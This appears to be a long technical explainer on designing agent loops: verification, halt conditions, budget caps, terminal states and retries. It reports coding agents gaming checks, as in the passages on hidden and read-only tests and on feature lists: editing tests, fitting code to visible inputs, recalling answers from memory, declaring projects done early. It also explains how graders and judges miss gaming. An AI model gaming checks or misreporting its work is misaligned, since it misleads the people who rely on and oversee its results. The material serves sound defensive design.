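Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. A pass on such a problem may measure what the model has memorised.

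OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some had the opposite fault, with tests that covered too little and so could pass an incomplete solution. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often chose this as the main fault. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

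Experts had selected these tests, and many laboratories had used them. A company's own tests have usually had less scrutiny, and code with security holes can pass them, as in the study by Bai and colleagues.

### Keeping the check out of reach

Hiding the tests removes the easiest ways to game them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it cut cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 passed 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the tests from earlier requests, which checked that existing features still worked. An agent can use visible tests to notice that it has broken something and to learn names and conventions that the next task relies on.

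Read-only tests are a compromise, since the agent can run them and learn from the failures but cannot edit them. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only access restored performance on ordinary problems. It worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests, but it did not stop an agent from writing code to suit the inputs it could see. A loop can use read-only tests to guide the work and hidden tests to decide when it is finished.

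A hidden test is safe only if the agent's code can't reach it. To test a program, a grader has to run it, and a program that runs beside the tests may be able to read the answers or alter the report. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe SplitBench, a system that keeps the program separate from the tests. It copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment, and a trusted grader outside that environment sends in each input and receives only the output. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives "ace". The grader sends the expression and compares the reply with "ace", which never enters the environment where the agent's code runs.

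Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks for use in SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 each. Its grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. They then had agents try to pass without solving the tasks. These agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the rest passed because the original tests were too weak, a problem that remains even when separating the answers from the agent's code protects the tests from tampering.

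The same principle applies to business tasks. If an agent issues refunds, the check should read the billing system through an account the agent cannot use, rather than rely on a log the agent writes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) applies a similar rule to software upgrades. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source and queries the running application for its version of the Rails web framework. The configuration file would show only what the agent had written there.

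### Using several checks

Since each check has gaps, a loop can require several to pass. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose two checks each accept 20% of wrong results. If their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong results pass both. If they accept the same wrong results because both miss the same requirement, 20% still pass. Requiring both checks also rejects more correct results. If each independently rejects 10% of them, together they reject 19%.

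Different kinds of checks are more likely to have different gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for test gaming, compared held-out tests, a program that detects edits to the test files, and models that judge the agent's work. The model judges were much better at finding gaming than the held-out tests, partly because agents often mixed a general solution with code aimed at the visible tests, and so passed many of the held-out tests too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also points out that passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones is not in itself evidence of gaming, since an honest solution can have a bug.

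A judge is not reliable enough to replace the tests. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models detected 86% to 89% of cheating cases on short programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. A judge is better used as a second check on work that has passed the tests, with the power to reject that work but not to override a failed test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers did this in training. They ran each submission's tests in a separate environment, then had a judge examine the submissions that passed for signs of gaming.

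### Goals that only partly reduce to checks

Many tasks cannot be fully checked mechanically. No query can determine whether a report is persuasive, and a request as vague as the one for a personal branding presence does not describe a result. Evidence-carrying termination has the same limit, because its verifier can recompute a sum but cannot check an argument that way.

Code can often check part of a goal. Suppose an agent has to write a help page about refunds. Code can confirm that the page loads, that its links work, and that the deadline it gives matches the company's policy. A judge model or a person has to assess whether a worried customer would understand the page. The loop can continue until the mechanical checks pass, then send the page for review. Its terminal state should record the two parts separately, such as "links and deadline verified, clarity not yet reviewed", so that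 readers don't mistake passing the mechanical checks for approval of the whole page.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, runs tests and style checks, then gives their output and the agent's changes to a grader. The grader can therefore detect when a test passed only because the agent had rewritten it. The scoring criteria enter the agent's environment only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot tailor its work to them.

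This arrangement leaves the final decision to a grader's judgement, which can be wrong. Blocking completion until the mechanical check passes is safer when the check covers something essential, such as whether the customer received the money, but riskier when it measures a proxy for what the user wants, such as code coverage in Trail of Bits' search for bugs in zlib.

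## Fixing the halt conditions before the loop starts

Whether a model or ordinary code runs the check, somebody has to choose what it tests, how strict it is and how long the agent may keep trying. The agent can make these choices as it works, or a person can make them before the first turn. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) proposes writing them down in a loop specification, a document that sets out the goal, the check, the stopping rule, what starts the loop and where it keeps its notes.

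### Why choose the stop first

Suppose an agent is trying to bring a page's response time below 120 ms and has reached 126 ms after two hours. If nobody has fixed the target, the agent can decide, perhaps for sensible reasons, that 126 ms is good enough. But it has then chosen the standard for its own work after seeing the result. Macedo recommends a "frozen yardstick", meaning the same test on every turn, which also makes results comparable between turns. An improvement from 135 to 126 ms means little if the agent changed the benchmark in between.

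Writing the check also shows whether the task can be checked. In Macedo's authoring tool, sandeco-loop, the user first answers whether the result of one turn would change what the agent does next. If it wouldn't, a scheduled prompt is enough. The user then supplies a concrete command or test that proves a turn worked. A user who can't supply one for "a personal branding presence" finds this out before paying for 1,966 iterations. Macedo has no data on whether specifications written this way lead to better results.

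The need for early limits is clearest when an agent can take irreversible actions. A spending limit added after an agent has paid out $30,000 protects only the remaining money. At PocketOS the whole loss took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to add a limit.

Limits set in advance also let the user work out the worst case before authorising the run. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a formula for jobs with several stages, in which a failed stage can send work back to an earlier one:

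most attempts = (R + 1) × sum of the attempt limits of all stages

R is the number of times the job may send work back. With three stages of 4 attempts each and R = 2, the job can make at most 36 attempts: 12 before any work is sent back and 12 after each of the two returns. All stages must share this limit. If each had its own, two stages could return work to each other forever, because every return restores the attempts they have used. The count must also survive a crash, so Bhardwaj and colleagues' program reads it from a permanent record. When they removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended.

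A limit has no effect until code enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

### The goal check

A verified goal is the only halt condition that shows the task succeeded. After each turn, the harness checks whether the goal has been met and ends the loop if it has.

Fixing a halt condition before the loop starts fails when the check can pass without the work being done. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. For example, a check that a page has no broken links passes if the agent deletes every link. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent loops, in code that had already passed review. One, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that resembled those in its reference list, so it never examined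 an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

The author can test the check by running it on work known to be wrong and confirming that the work fails. If a test gives inconsistent results, the loop can require several passes in a row. A faulty program that passes the test 70% of the time will pass three independent runs 34% of the time.

### Caps on turns, tokens, time and money

A turn cap is a counter in the harness. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Failure Mode* (2026), a short newsletter, suggests a cap of 10 for a job that should take 5 steps. It describes an agent fixing a test suite that finds another failing test after each repair, until it has reworked half the code base in 47 tool calls. The newsletter advises against relying on the agent to count its own steps, so the counter should be in code, but its sample instructions for Claude Code put the limit in the prompt. Caps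 on nested loops multiply, so an outer loop of 10 passes around an inner loop of 20 turns allows 200 turns.

Turns vary greatly in length and price, so many loops also limit tokens, time or money. The harness adds up the tokens used in each call, multiplies them by their price, and reads the elapsed time from a clock. If it checks these totals against the limits only between turns, one long turn can exceed a limit. A run that has spent $4.80 of a $5.00 budget can start a turn that costs $0.90 and finish at $5.70.

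Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also enforce the ceiling during a turn. They reserve part of the budget for a written handover, so a 60-minute limit with a 5-minute reserve stops the work after 55 minutes. A check that has already started may run past the limit, because an interrupted check produces no verdict.

Not every harness offers all these budgets. An open-source harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026 limits only the number of rounds, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, and its documentation defers limits on tokens, price and time.

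None of these budgets measures harm. A $5,000 refund may use no more tokens than a $5 one, so an agent that moves money also needs a limit on how much it moves.

### Repeated errors and lack of progress

To detect a repeated error, the harness compares each error message with earlier ones and stops after, for example, the third match. It first has to remove details such as times and request numbers, which would prevent an exact match. If a message is vague, the harness can count different faults as the same one. For example, "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" might come from a used-up quota on one turn and a brief outage on the next.

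A simple way for the harness to detect lack of progress is to compare the state of the work after each turn. It computes a digest of the files or database records and stops the loop if the digest hasn't changed for, say, three turns. This will wrongly stop an agent that spends three turns reading. If the digest includes a log file that records the time, the test will never stop a stuck agent, because the log changes every turn. The test can also miss an agent that makes an edit and then undoes it, unless the harness compares each digest with all the earlier ones.

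The harness can also measure how many lines each turn changes. If the count falls from 120 to 30, then 4, then 2, the agent may be polishing finished work. But a one-character edit can fix a serious bug, so small changes don't show that the work is complete.

A measure tied to the goal, such as the number of failing tests, is usually more informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues take this measure from the check's evidence, not from the agent's account of its effort. If the loop allows m attempts in total and w in a row without a change in the measure, and the last change came at attempt j, the loop makes at most min(m, j + w) attempts. With m = 20, w = 3 and j = 5, it stops by attempt 8.

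Any change restarts this count, even a change for the worse, so an agent that alternately breaks and repairs the same test would keep running until attempt 20. Restarting the count only when the agent beats its best result would stop that agent sooner, but it would also stop some agents that have to break something temporarily to make a larger repair.

### Fatal errors and approvals

Some errors, such as an expired password, make further attempts pointless. The harness has to distinguish these from errors the agent can repair, and the error message alone may not be enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a malformed file that the check cannot read. If the agent wrote the file, the loop should continue so the agent can fix it. If the file holds the check's own reference data, which the agent may not change, the loop should stop. A careful author will already have listed the files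 the agent must not touch, so the harness can check that list to decide.

Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checks treated empty or malformed work from the agent as a harness fault, so the run stopped even though the agent could have tried again.

An approval rule holds an irreversible action until a person agrees to it. The harness checks each tool call against a list of actions that need approval, which might include deletions and payments above $200. Macedo examined fifty loops in a public catalogue and found approval steps in 36% of them, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial or external, or took place in live systems.

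The rule fails if the list omits a dangerous action or describes only part of its effect. A person asked to approve the deletion of the PocketOS database might not have known that the same call would delete the backups. Waiting for approval can also delay an overnight run until morning, so the harness should continue with any work that doesn't need the approval.

### Terminal states

Bhardwaj and colleagues use five terminal states: DONE, HALT, PAUSE, KILLED and ERROR. Macedo's list separates a stalled run from one that exhausted its budget, and adds a state for runs that found nothing to do. The two lists can be combined:

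| Terminal state | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The check passed | Use the result |
| Nothing to do | No work was waiting | Wait for the next scheduled run |
| Stalled | Progress stopped before the run reached a cap | Change the instructions or the approach |
| Budget spent | The run reached a cap and the check had not passed | Decide whether to pay for more |
| Blocked | The agent needs an approval or access it lacks | Supply it and resume |
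| Error | The check or the harness failed, so the state of the work is unknown | Repair the fault |
| Killed | A person or a safeguard stopped the run | Find out why before restarting |

If a harness records a run that exhausts its budget as a success, it creates a false success even when the model has made no false statement. Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass the check, 30 reach the budget cap and 10 end in errors. Counting the capped runs as successes raises the success rate from 60% to 90%. Lowering the cap could raise it further, because some runs that now end in errors would reach the cap first.

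A run can also reach its cap just as it finishes the job. In the auth.ts example, the tests had passed but the harness returned an error. The harness should therefore run the check after the last permitted turn and record "budget spent" only if the check fails.

Confusing bad work with a broken check can hide failures too. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their checks on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the checks returned no judgement on 84 of them. Those cases dropped out of the calculation, so the results looked better than they should have.

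Macedo found that 74% of the fifty loops named their terminal states. That figure comes from one researcher's reading of the catalogue entries, so it doesn't show how many harnesses enforce the distinctions.

### Semantic early stopping

Lack of progress is harder to detect in written work, because an agent can keep rewording a text without improving it. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a way to stop the loop when the text's meaning no longer changes. One model (the Writer) drafts an answer to a question, another (the Critic) comments on the draft, and the Writer revises it.

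An embedding model converts each draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The program then compares successive drafts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and Shrivastava counts anything below 0.06 as no real change. From the second round on, the program tries four rules in this order:

1. Stop if the Critic has approved the draft.
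2. Stop if the last two distances were both below 0.06.
3. Stop if a judge model's quality score has not risen since the previous draft. This rule applies only after a warm-up period.
4. Stop if the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

A user can switch off any of the first three rules, but not the last, which caps the number of rounds. The cap guarantees that the loop ends, whatever the drafts contain, because the round counter rises by one each time. This assumes that every model call returns, so each call also needs a time limit in case it hangs.

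In one run, the question was "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" and the correct answer was "no". The draft grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds. The distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second rule stopped the loop at round 4.

To compare stopping rules fairly, Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every rule to the same drafts. The questions came from the HotpotQA benchmark and require facts from more than one passage. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 1, and the six-round baseline averaged 0.670.

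| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and maximum only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four rules | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Draft with the highest score | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full version used the most tokens of any practical rule because the judge had to score every draft. The distance rule saved over a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a plain cap of three rounds saved more. Stopping after the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of the practical options. The experiment is better evidence for stopping before round six than for measuring meaning. Runs that relied on the Critic's approval to stop always continued to round six.

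The last row suggests that a better draft often existed but none of the rules could identify it. Part of that gap is luck, because the draft was selected and graded using the same noisy score. The results may differ for longer texts or stronger models, since HotpotQA answers are short and an 8-billion-parameter model served as Writer, Critic and judge. The distance rule also cannot show that a draft is correct, because two wrong drafts can be as similar as two right ones.

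### A feature list that starts with every item failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a done condition for projects that take many sessions. Without one, an agent starting a new session would often see that some features were already built and declare the whole project done. Agents also tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature.

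In Anthropic's harness, the first session only prepares the project. An initializer agent expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature and the field `"passes": false`. For example, one entry says that the "New Chat" button should create a fresh conversation, and its test steps include clicking the button and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also writes a start-up script and a progress log.

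Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe what happens in each later session. The coding agent reads the progress log, starts the application and runs a quick test to check that it still works. It then chooses one failing feature, builds it and tries it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and changes `passes` to true. Sessions continue until no feature is marked as failing.

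If every feature starts out marked as failing, an unexamined feature keeps the loop running. A loop that halts when its list of known bugs is empty can stop before anyone has looked for bugs.

The list doesn't remove the problem of self-judgement, because the coding agent still marks its own work. Seven Mental, a site with Chinese-language notes on the post, reports that the agent may change only the `passes` field and may not edit or delete the test descriptions. Anthropic's team also chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the format cannot prevent such edits. A harness could prevent them by comparing the list with a protected copy after each session and letting a separate test program set `passes`.

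### A nightly loop over 400 refund requests

Suppose a shop has an agent process 400 refund requests each night, starting at 1 a.m. The expected total is about $16,000. Before the agent starts, the harness saves a copy of the list of request numbers. The harness also has read-only access to the payment ledger, the shop's record of money paid, through an account the agent cannot use.

The harness counts a request as settled if the ledger shows exactly one refund for that request number, to the right customer and for the amount that code calculated from the order. It also counts a request as settled if the ledger shows no refund and the request is waiting in the staff queue with a reason. The job is done when all 400 requests on the saved list are settled. A condition such as "no requests are waiting" would be too weak, because the agent could meet it by deleting the requests.

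The agent could still meet the real condition by sending all 400 requests to staff. The report therefore gives separate counts of paid and referred requests, and a person reviews any night with more than 80 referrals.

Each request is capped at 8 turns and a $200 refund. If the agent reaches the turn cap, or the refund would exceed $200, the harness sends the request to staff and moves on. The night is capped at 2,000 turns, $20,000 in refunds and four hours. Without the nightly turn cap, the individual caps would allow 3,200 turns. The harness checks the remaining money before each refund, so if the agent has paid out $19,950, it cannot issue another $80.

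Code selects the agent's first 10 requests so that they include partial refunds, old orders and foreign currencies. The harness checks them against the ledger and lets the agent continue only if it settled all 10 correctly. This check is good at catching common faults but not rare ones. If 20% of refunds are wrong, a random batch of 10 has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong refund, but if 1% are wrong, the chance is only about 10%.

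After the first batch, the harness checks each refund before the agent starts the next request, and the third mismatch ends the run. If 6% of refunds are wrong, the run ends after about 50 refunds on average, leaving three wrong payments to correct instead of the roughly 24 expected if the agent had processed all 400. Even at a 1% error rate, the remaining 390 requests would produce about four mismatches on average, so the run would probably stop early. The company may find this too strict and raise the limit the next morning, but the agent can't raise it during the night.

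Payments may take a minute to reach the ledger, so the harness waits before treating a missing payment as a mismatch. The payment system accepts only one refund per request number, so a repeated call can't pay the customer twice.

| What ends the run | Terminal state | What the harness reports |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 requests are settled | Done | The numbers paid and referred, and the total paid |
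| A mismatch in the first 10 | Killed | The expected and actual payment, and the 390 requests not started |
| The third mismatch after that | Killed | All three mismatches, and which requests are settled or not started |
| A nightly cap | Budget spent | Which cap the run reached, and which requests remain |
| The harness cannot read the ledger | Error | The time of the last successful reading, and any payments since then |

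The program that starts the next night's run uses these states. After "budget spent", it adds the remaining requests to the new list. After "killed" or "error", it waits for a person to clear the fault. If all three had the same name, the program would either restart a faulty agent or leave customers waiting only because a run had spent its budget.

The ledger cannot show whether a customer was entitled to a refund. If the agent misreads the policy and pays the correct amount for an order that doesn't qualify, the check passes. Someone still has to review a sample of the agent's decisions.

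### When fixed conditions get in the way

Exploratory work may have no end state that anyone can describe in advance. Macedo says a loop is the wrong tool for purely aesthetic goals and for new projects with no clear direction. Brownell, a practitioner quoted by VentureBeat, recommends goal loops for work such as migrations and repairing broken test suites, but would leave decisions that need design judgement to a person.

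A user can limit an exploration without knowing what it will find. For example, the specification could allow two hours and require a list of the approaches tried, with the evidence for each. "Done" would then mean that the list exists and its evidence checks out, even if the agent hasn't solved the underlying problem.

Detailed conditions can also commit an agent to early mistakes. Wilson said that the feature-list harness could specify hundreds of features at the outset and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The sprint contracts in Anthropic's later harness reduce this risk because the agents write the detailed criteria just before each stage, after seeing the results of earlier stages.

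Tight caps stop some runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that of 100 runs, 76 succeed within 12 turns, 4 would succeed between turns 13 and 30, and 20 never would. Raising the cap from 12 to 30 lets the four slow runs succeed, but it adds 360 turns for the 20 that fail and up to 72 for the slow runs. That is up to 108 extra turns per additional success, which may be worthwhile for a difficult software repair but wasteful for a routine refund that staff can handle in a few minutes.

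A company can't estimate these numbers from runs that its old cap cut off at turn 12, so it needs to let a sample run longer. Saving the work when a run reaches its cap also means a tight cap wastes less work, since a person can extend the budget without starting again.

Limits can also become outdated as models improve, which happened to the context resets and sprints in Anthropic's harnesses. This is clearest for limits that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as a low turn cap or a requirement to build one feature per session. A company can retest those with each new model and loosen them if the results hold up. The $200 refund limit depends mainly on how much the company can afford to lose on one mistake. A better model could justify a higher limit if it makes such mistakes rarer, though each one would still cost the company as much.

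## Whether retrying repairs failures or hides them

When a result fails a check and the loop still has budget, the loop usually tries again. A retry can repair the failure, but it also gives a wrong result another chance to pass. Which is more likely depends on how hard the task is for the agent and how often the check is wrong.

### Kinds of retry

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, lists 14 strategies that agents use after an error. A designer of loops mostly chooses among five options:

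- Repeat the attempt unchanged. This suits a brief outage, and it can also work because a model's output varies from run to run.
- Give the agent a record of what failed.
- Have the agent take a different approach, such as another tool or another design.
- Clear the context and start again from the original request.
- Give the task to a different model.

*Reflexion* (2023) is an early example of retrying with a record of what went wrong. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short summary of the feedback, which the harness adds to the context of the next attempt. After 12 rounds, the success rate on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, was 22 percentage points higher than that of strong baselines. The method depends on feedback that correctly identifies failures.

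### The retry formula

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The check has a false rejection rate a and a false acceptance rate b. If attempts and verdicts are independent, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The result is correct and the check accepts it, with probability p(1 − a).
- The result is wrong and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − p)b.
- The check rejects the result, and the loop tries again.

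A rejection returns the loop to where it started, so it doesn't change the odds between the two kinds of acceptance. For a loop that retries until the check accepts something:

chance of an accepted wrong result = (1 − p)b / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

Take a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. If p = 0.30, the formula gives 0.07 / (0.285 + 0.07), or about 20%, compared with 7% for a single attempt. If p = 0.05, it gives 67%. The table adds a loop with a limit of five attempts:

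| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 30% | No limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| 5% | 5 | 17.9% | 35.8% | 46.4% |
| 5% | No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

Allowing more attempts increases the number of tasks that end in an acceptance, but for a given p, the share of accepted results that are wrong stays the same. On the hard task, a single attempt usually ends in a visible failure, which a person can act on. Further attempts add two silent failures for every correct result.

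The retry limit should therefore depend on the quality of the check. If b falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the 67% falls to 17%. Eliminating false rejections would barely help, since it would lower the 67% only to 66%. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt itself, another try is worthwhile when

p(1 − a) × value of a correct result > (1 − p)b × harm of a silent failure

On the hard task with b = 0.10, this holds only if a silent failure does less than half as much harm as a correct result does good. With b = 0.01, it holds even if a silent failure does up to five times as much harm as a correct result does good.

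### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write fresh solutions until one passes a set of tests. The tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. The researchers used a larger set of tests for the same tasks to check which accepted solutions were correct.

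Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For several of them, a solution that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted solutions became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. The formula above doesn't predict this because it uses the same p for every task. Real tasks vary in difficulty. Easy ones leave the loop within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks.

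Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show that accepted solutions become less reliable with each retry. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that about 16% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the model should not attempt the tasks.

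In the experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted when the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one. The decline was much slower for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their models wrote each solution from scratch, whereas an agent can read the failed test and respond to it.

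### When the errors are not independent

Retrying looks more productive than it is when every attempt is treated as independent, with the same average chance of success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Based on the measured success rates, the expected figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

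Coding agents also gain less from retrying than they would if their attempts succeeded or failed independently. According to figures collected in Yang (2026), *Why Retrying Fails*, USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independence would predict 86.7%. The five-attempt figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they don't account for the difficulty of recognising the correct attempt.

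Errors in the check can also be correlated, which can make the formula too pessimistic. In the hard-task example, p is 0.05 and the average false acceptance rate is 10%. If the tests miss every error on one task in ten and catch every error on the other nine, a loop without a limit ends in a wrong result on about 9.5% of tasks instead of 67%. Nearly all the wrong results come from the badly tested tasks, usually on the first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues likewise traced most of their effect to tasks with poor tests. A company that knows only its check's average error rate can't tell whether the errors are correlated in this way, so it needs to grade repeated attempts at the same tasks.

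Feedback can also raise the error rate. If an agent starts fitting its work to the visible tests, as some did in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, a wrong result becomes more likely to pass with each retry.

Adding more checks of the same kind does little to catch shared errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programs and tests that rested on the same false premise. On one benchmark, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system picked a wrong program when a correct one was available.

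### Whether changing something beats repeating

There is little direct evidence that changing the approach works better than repeating it when the same attempt keeps failing on the same tasks, and most experiments vary the context instead. Changing the approach still seems the obvious response, and Anthropic told its web-design agent to refine a promising design or switch to a new one.

Yang argues that failed attempts left in the context make later ones worse, so a loop should always clear the context before retrying. The main evidence comes from a coding agent made by the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure after three would be 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the contaminated context. But USEagent had an even larger gap with fresh attempts, so differences in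 difficulty between problems could explain both gaps. Yang's model fits the Verdent result almost exactly because Yang calculated one of its parameters from that result.

More direct tests give mixed results. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Gumaan in which small models were more likely to repeat a failed call when they could see it and its error message. But Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that removing the failed exchange caused severe stopping failures in Llama models. Keeping the exchange and reporting the error in a new user message avoided these failures.

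In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), giving a coding agent a fresh context changed how it failed but not how often it succeeded, with 20 attempts in each condition. The 40 runs produced 37 different failed patches. A new attempt with a clean start was given all the failed patches for its task, labelled as failures, and didn't succeed either. It came close on one task, where 99 of 100 relevant tests passed. A record of what failed may be of little use if it doesn't show what would work.

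Error-specific advice seems more useful than a general instruction to retry. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that at first answered every error by telling the agent to try again. Its developers then sorted errors into six types, each with its own guidance, such as reading the file again, and report substantially better recovery. They also capped these prompts at three for the same error.

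*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restarting from the current specification when the agent has misunderstood the request and later corrections have no effect. It also warns that an inaccurate summary carries the same mistake into the new run.

Retrying with a different model helps only if that model does better on the tasks the first one still fails, and its average score doesn't show whether it does. Iyengar found that the success rates of the small Llama model and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems were correlated at 0.80, so the two mostly had trouble with the same problems.

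All of these methods need something to report a failure first. Woo and colleagues raised success rates on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but they measured no gain on 24 tasks that mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data.

### Keeping the best result

The best version may not be the last, as in Anthropic's web-design experiment, so the harness should save a copy of the work after each attempt, along with the evidence from the check. Suppose three attempts at a 120 ms response-time target reach 128, 121 and 133 ms before the budget runs out. A loop that keeps only its last result would return the 133 ms version. The harness should return the 121 ms version and report "budget spent".

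Choosing among saved attempts can help a great deal if the verifier is good. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent solved 55.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and 68.2% when it made eight attempts and a verifier model picked one. Two other verifiers, choosing from attempts by the same agent, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. One stopped improving after about five attempts, and the other became erratic after three. The useful number of retries therefore depended on the verifier.

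The highest-scoring attempt can also be a wrong one that happens to do unusually well on the check, and more attempts make this more likely. Ranking attempts by a measurement such as response time is safer than ranking them by a judge's general impression, but a test is still needed to confirm that the page works.

### Retrying an action that already worked

A harness can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't take back a payment. Suppose an agent sends a $40 refund and the request times out. The payment service may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have paid the customer even though its reply never arrived. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that methods like Reflexion help when the agent reasoned badly. If the payment went through, the agent has no bad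 reasoning to correct, and a retry pays the customer twice.

The standard protection is an idempotency key, a request identifier that stays the same across retries. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original outcome instead of making another payment. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what happens in each case, shown here as the number of payments made:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with the original key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
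|---|---|---|---|
| It failed before paying | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still in progress and will pay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It paid, but the payment is not yet visible | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A retry is justified only if the service guarantees that reusing the original key prevents a duplicate, or if reliable evidence shows that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds no payment isn't enough, because the payment may still be pending.

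Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs with simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. After a timeout, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had taken effect. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, the same check found no completed action, and they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

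Waiting before the check works if the service has a short, known limit on delays. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited at least 120 seconds before checking completed 99% of runs with no missing or duplicate action. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs met that standard even with an assumed limit of one hour, and runs took 50 minutes on average.

Keys worked better. When Li made them available for every action that could create a duplicate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests 432 times with the original key, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first requests sent without a key and from two retries that changed the key, one by adding "-retry1" to the end.

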